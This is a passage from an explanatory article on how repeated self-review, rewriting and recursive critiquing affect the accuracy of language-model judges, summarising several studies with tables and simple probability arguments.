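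As with a single second review, a changed verdict can be a warning sign even when reviews lower accuracy. In the loop with *c* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, 69% of verdicts stay unchanged through three reviews, and 85% of those are correct. Among the verdicts that changed at least once, the original was correct in 69% of cases. A change is a warning sign only if *w* is greater than *c*. If a review is more likely to change a correct verdict than a wrong one, the unchanged verdicts are less likely to be correct than the original verdicts were on average.

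### Revising answers

Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested their loop on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 89% on the 2024 problems and from 74% to 83% on the 2025 problems. On nine problems that the model had failed to solve even by majority vote, average accuracy over the last ten rounds ranged from 0% to 80%, which is strong evidence that *c* and *w* vary by case.

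A majority vote over those rounds solved five of the nine, including one on which only 20% of the answers were right. The right answer could still win because the wrong answers were scattered over many values. A judge that chooses between two verdicts doesn't have this advantage, since all its wrong verdicts on a case are the same. Voting over many rounds then gives the right verdict only if *w* is greater than *c*.

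Letting the model decide when to stop worked less well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tried a loop that accepted a solution after five consecutive approvals and gave up after ten consecutive rejections. It solved only two of the nine problems. If a model approves a wrong solution 80% of the time, and each check is independent, it will approve that solution five times in a row 33% of the time. For a version without the rule for giving up, the researchers proved that a loop that starts with a wrong solution will end with a correct one at most half the time if the chance of five mistaken approvals in a row is at least as high as the chance that a revision fixes a rejected solution.

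*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that revised their answers up to five times. When the models wrote free-form answers, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds and then levelled off or fell. On multiple-choice questions the models changed few answers, so they rarely lost correct ones but usually failed to fix their mistakes. A judge choosing between fixed verdicts is closer to the multiple-choice case.

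Accuracy in these experiments often moved slightly up and down between rounds. Chance is a simpler explanation than the kind of swing in the loop with *c* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.9, which requires *c* and *w* to add up to more than 1 and is probably not the cause here. With 100 cases, *c* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, accuracy at the limit would typically move by about three percentage points per round, because the numbers of fixed and spoiled results vary.

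Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told models to make their answers less biased or toxic, and also tested other tasks, such as answering questions about images. Performance improved and then levelled off, usually after one round for multiple-choice questions and later for written text. But when the researchers gave immoral instructions instead, a probe showed that the model's activations converged towards toxicity.

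The model's uncertainty kept falling after its performance had levelled off. If judges behave the same way, their confidence after many reviews will be a misleading predictor of error, because it rises without any gain in accuracy.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of convergence in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times. They measured each change by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced (the edit distance), divided by the length of the longer version.

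| | Randomness off | Default randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that a rewrite left unchanged at least once | 100% | 94% |
| Average number of rewrites before this happened | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Abstracts that the tenth rewrite left unchanged | 92% | 56% |
| Average size of the tenth change | 0.03% | 0.55% |

With default randomness, the average change after *t* rewrites closely followed the curve 0.0585*e*^(−0.923*t*) + 0.007. The first term shrinks by about 60% per round, and the second is a constant level of small edits that never disappears. At least 19 of the 50 abstracts were unchanged in an earlier rewrite but changed again in the tenth, so one unchanged round doesn't prove that a text has stopped changing.

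The instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrasing encouraged convergence. The model also had to preserve every claim, so a false claim in the original should survive all ten rewrites. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the final version of all ten abstracts it compared, which is evidence of better writing but not of correctness. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the changes stay small. That saves compute, but a judge's operator would still need another way to find errors that repeated review leaves unchanged.

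### Critiques of critiques

In the loops so far, each round replaces the result before it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a stack that keeps every level:

1. Two people or models independently answer a question.
2. A critic reads both answers and gives its own answer with reasons. A second critic does the same.
3. A second-level critic reads the answers and both critiques, then gives its own answer.
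4. A third-level critic reads all of this and a pair of second-level critiques, then gives the final answer.

Wen and colleagues hypothesized that each level is easier than the one below. Because a stack takes more work, they compared it with majority votes that required similar effort. They counted a second-level critique as five units of work, the same as five separate answers. In the main experiment, 32 graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

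| Task | One answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

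Second-level critiques beat votes among answers by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points, but their lead over votes among critiques was at most 4.0 points, or fewer than three questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first critique. A third level, tested on two tasks, added four correct answers in English and two in mathematics. It also beat the votes that took similar effort by a few questions.

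People's confidence in their answers rose at each level, from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 in English. The dot experiment in the first section instead measured confidence in a confidence rating.

Wen and colleagues then had people assess answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, where the models did better than people working alone. TEM4 is a Chinese test for university students of English.

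| Task and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person's critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| TEM4, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| TEM4, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they had just read, so people can improve on a model that outperforms them. But the third level was worse than the second in three of the four rows, which does not support the idea that assessment keeps getting easier. The comparisons also used the model's individual outputs, and a vote among those outputs might have been as accurate as the people were.

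When models did every step, critiques at any level rarely improved on the original answers. There were some gains on questions that a model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% for single answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels of critique. Choosing questions by their low initial scores exaggerates the gains at later levels, because some of those scores were low by chance.

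A simple argument explains why extra levels often add so little. Suppose a critic accepts any answer that its two inputs share, and picks one at random when they differ. Its accuracy is then

P(both right) + ½P(exactly one right),

which is just the average accuracy of the two inputs. This holds even if their errors are correlated. A critic can improve on its inputs only by choosing the right one more than half the time when they disagree, or by rejecting an error that they share.

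When both inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B's first-level critique was right 1.1% of the time. When exactly one was right, its critiques were right 55.5%, 55.7% and 52.3% of the time at the first, second and third levels. If the inputs split like this on 30% of questions, the first level would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. Gemma 2 9B was right on only 42.3% of such splits at the first level, and it gave a wrong answer in more than a third of the cases where both inputs were right. Before adding a level, an operator can run the same test on labelled cases where two verdicts disagree and check whether the reviewer picks the right one clearly more than half the time.
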